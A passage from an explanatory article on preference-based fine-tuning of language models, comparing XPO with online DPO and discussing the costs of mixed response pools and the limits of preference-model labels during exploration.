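The last row is another team's model, whose training used four times as many generated responses per prompt. XPO beat online DPO with the same amount of data, but Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three to four points on the chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's lead on either benchmark. The trial also does not test the theory's hardest case, where the starting model almost never writes a good response.

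### The cost of mixed pools

Mixing fresh responses with a fixed source costs less as a way to widen a pool because developers can label the fixed part once and reuse it. In Chen and colleagues' model, a smaller on-policy share also makes oscillation less likely. However, some of the labels go to responses that the final model would hardly ever give. In XPO's mixed pairs, only the new response avoids this problem, and because every pair contains one, every pair needs a new label.

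Using a preference model to compare responses makes new labels nearly free, but the model is least reliable on responses unlike those in the pool it was trained on, and an exploration bonus is designed to push the policy toward such responses. If the model overrates an unfamiliar response, the policy produces it more often, and the next round of labels from the same model repeats the error. The guarantee for XPO assumes that each label reflects the true preferences, so developers need human judges or another source of evidence outside the old pool for the comparisons that exploration needs most.
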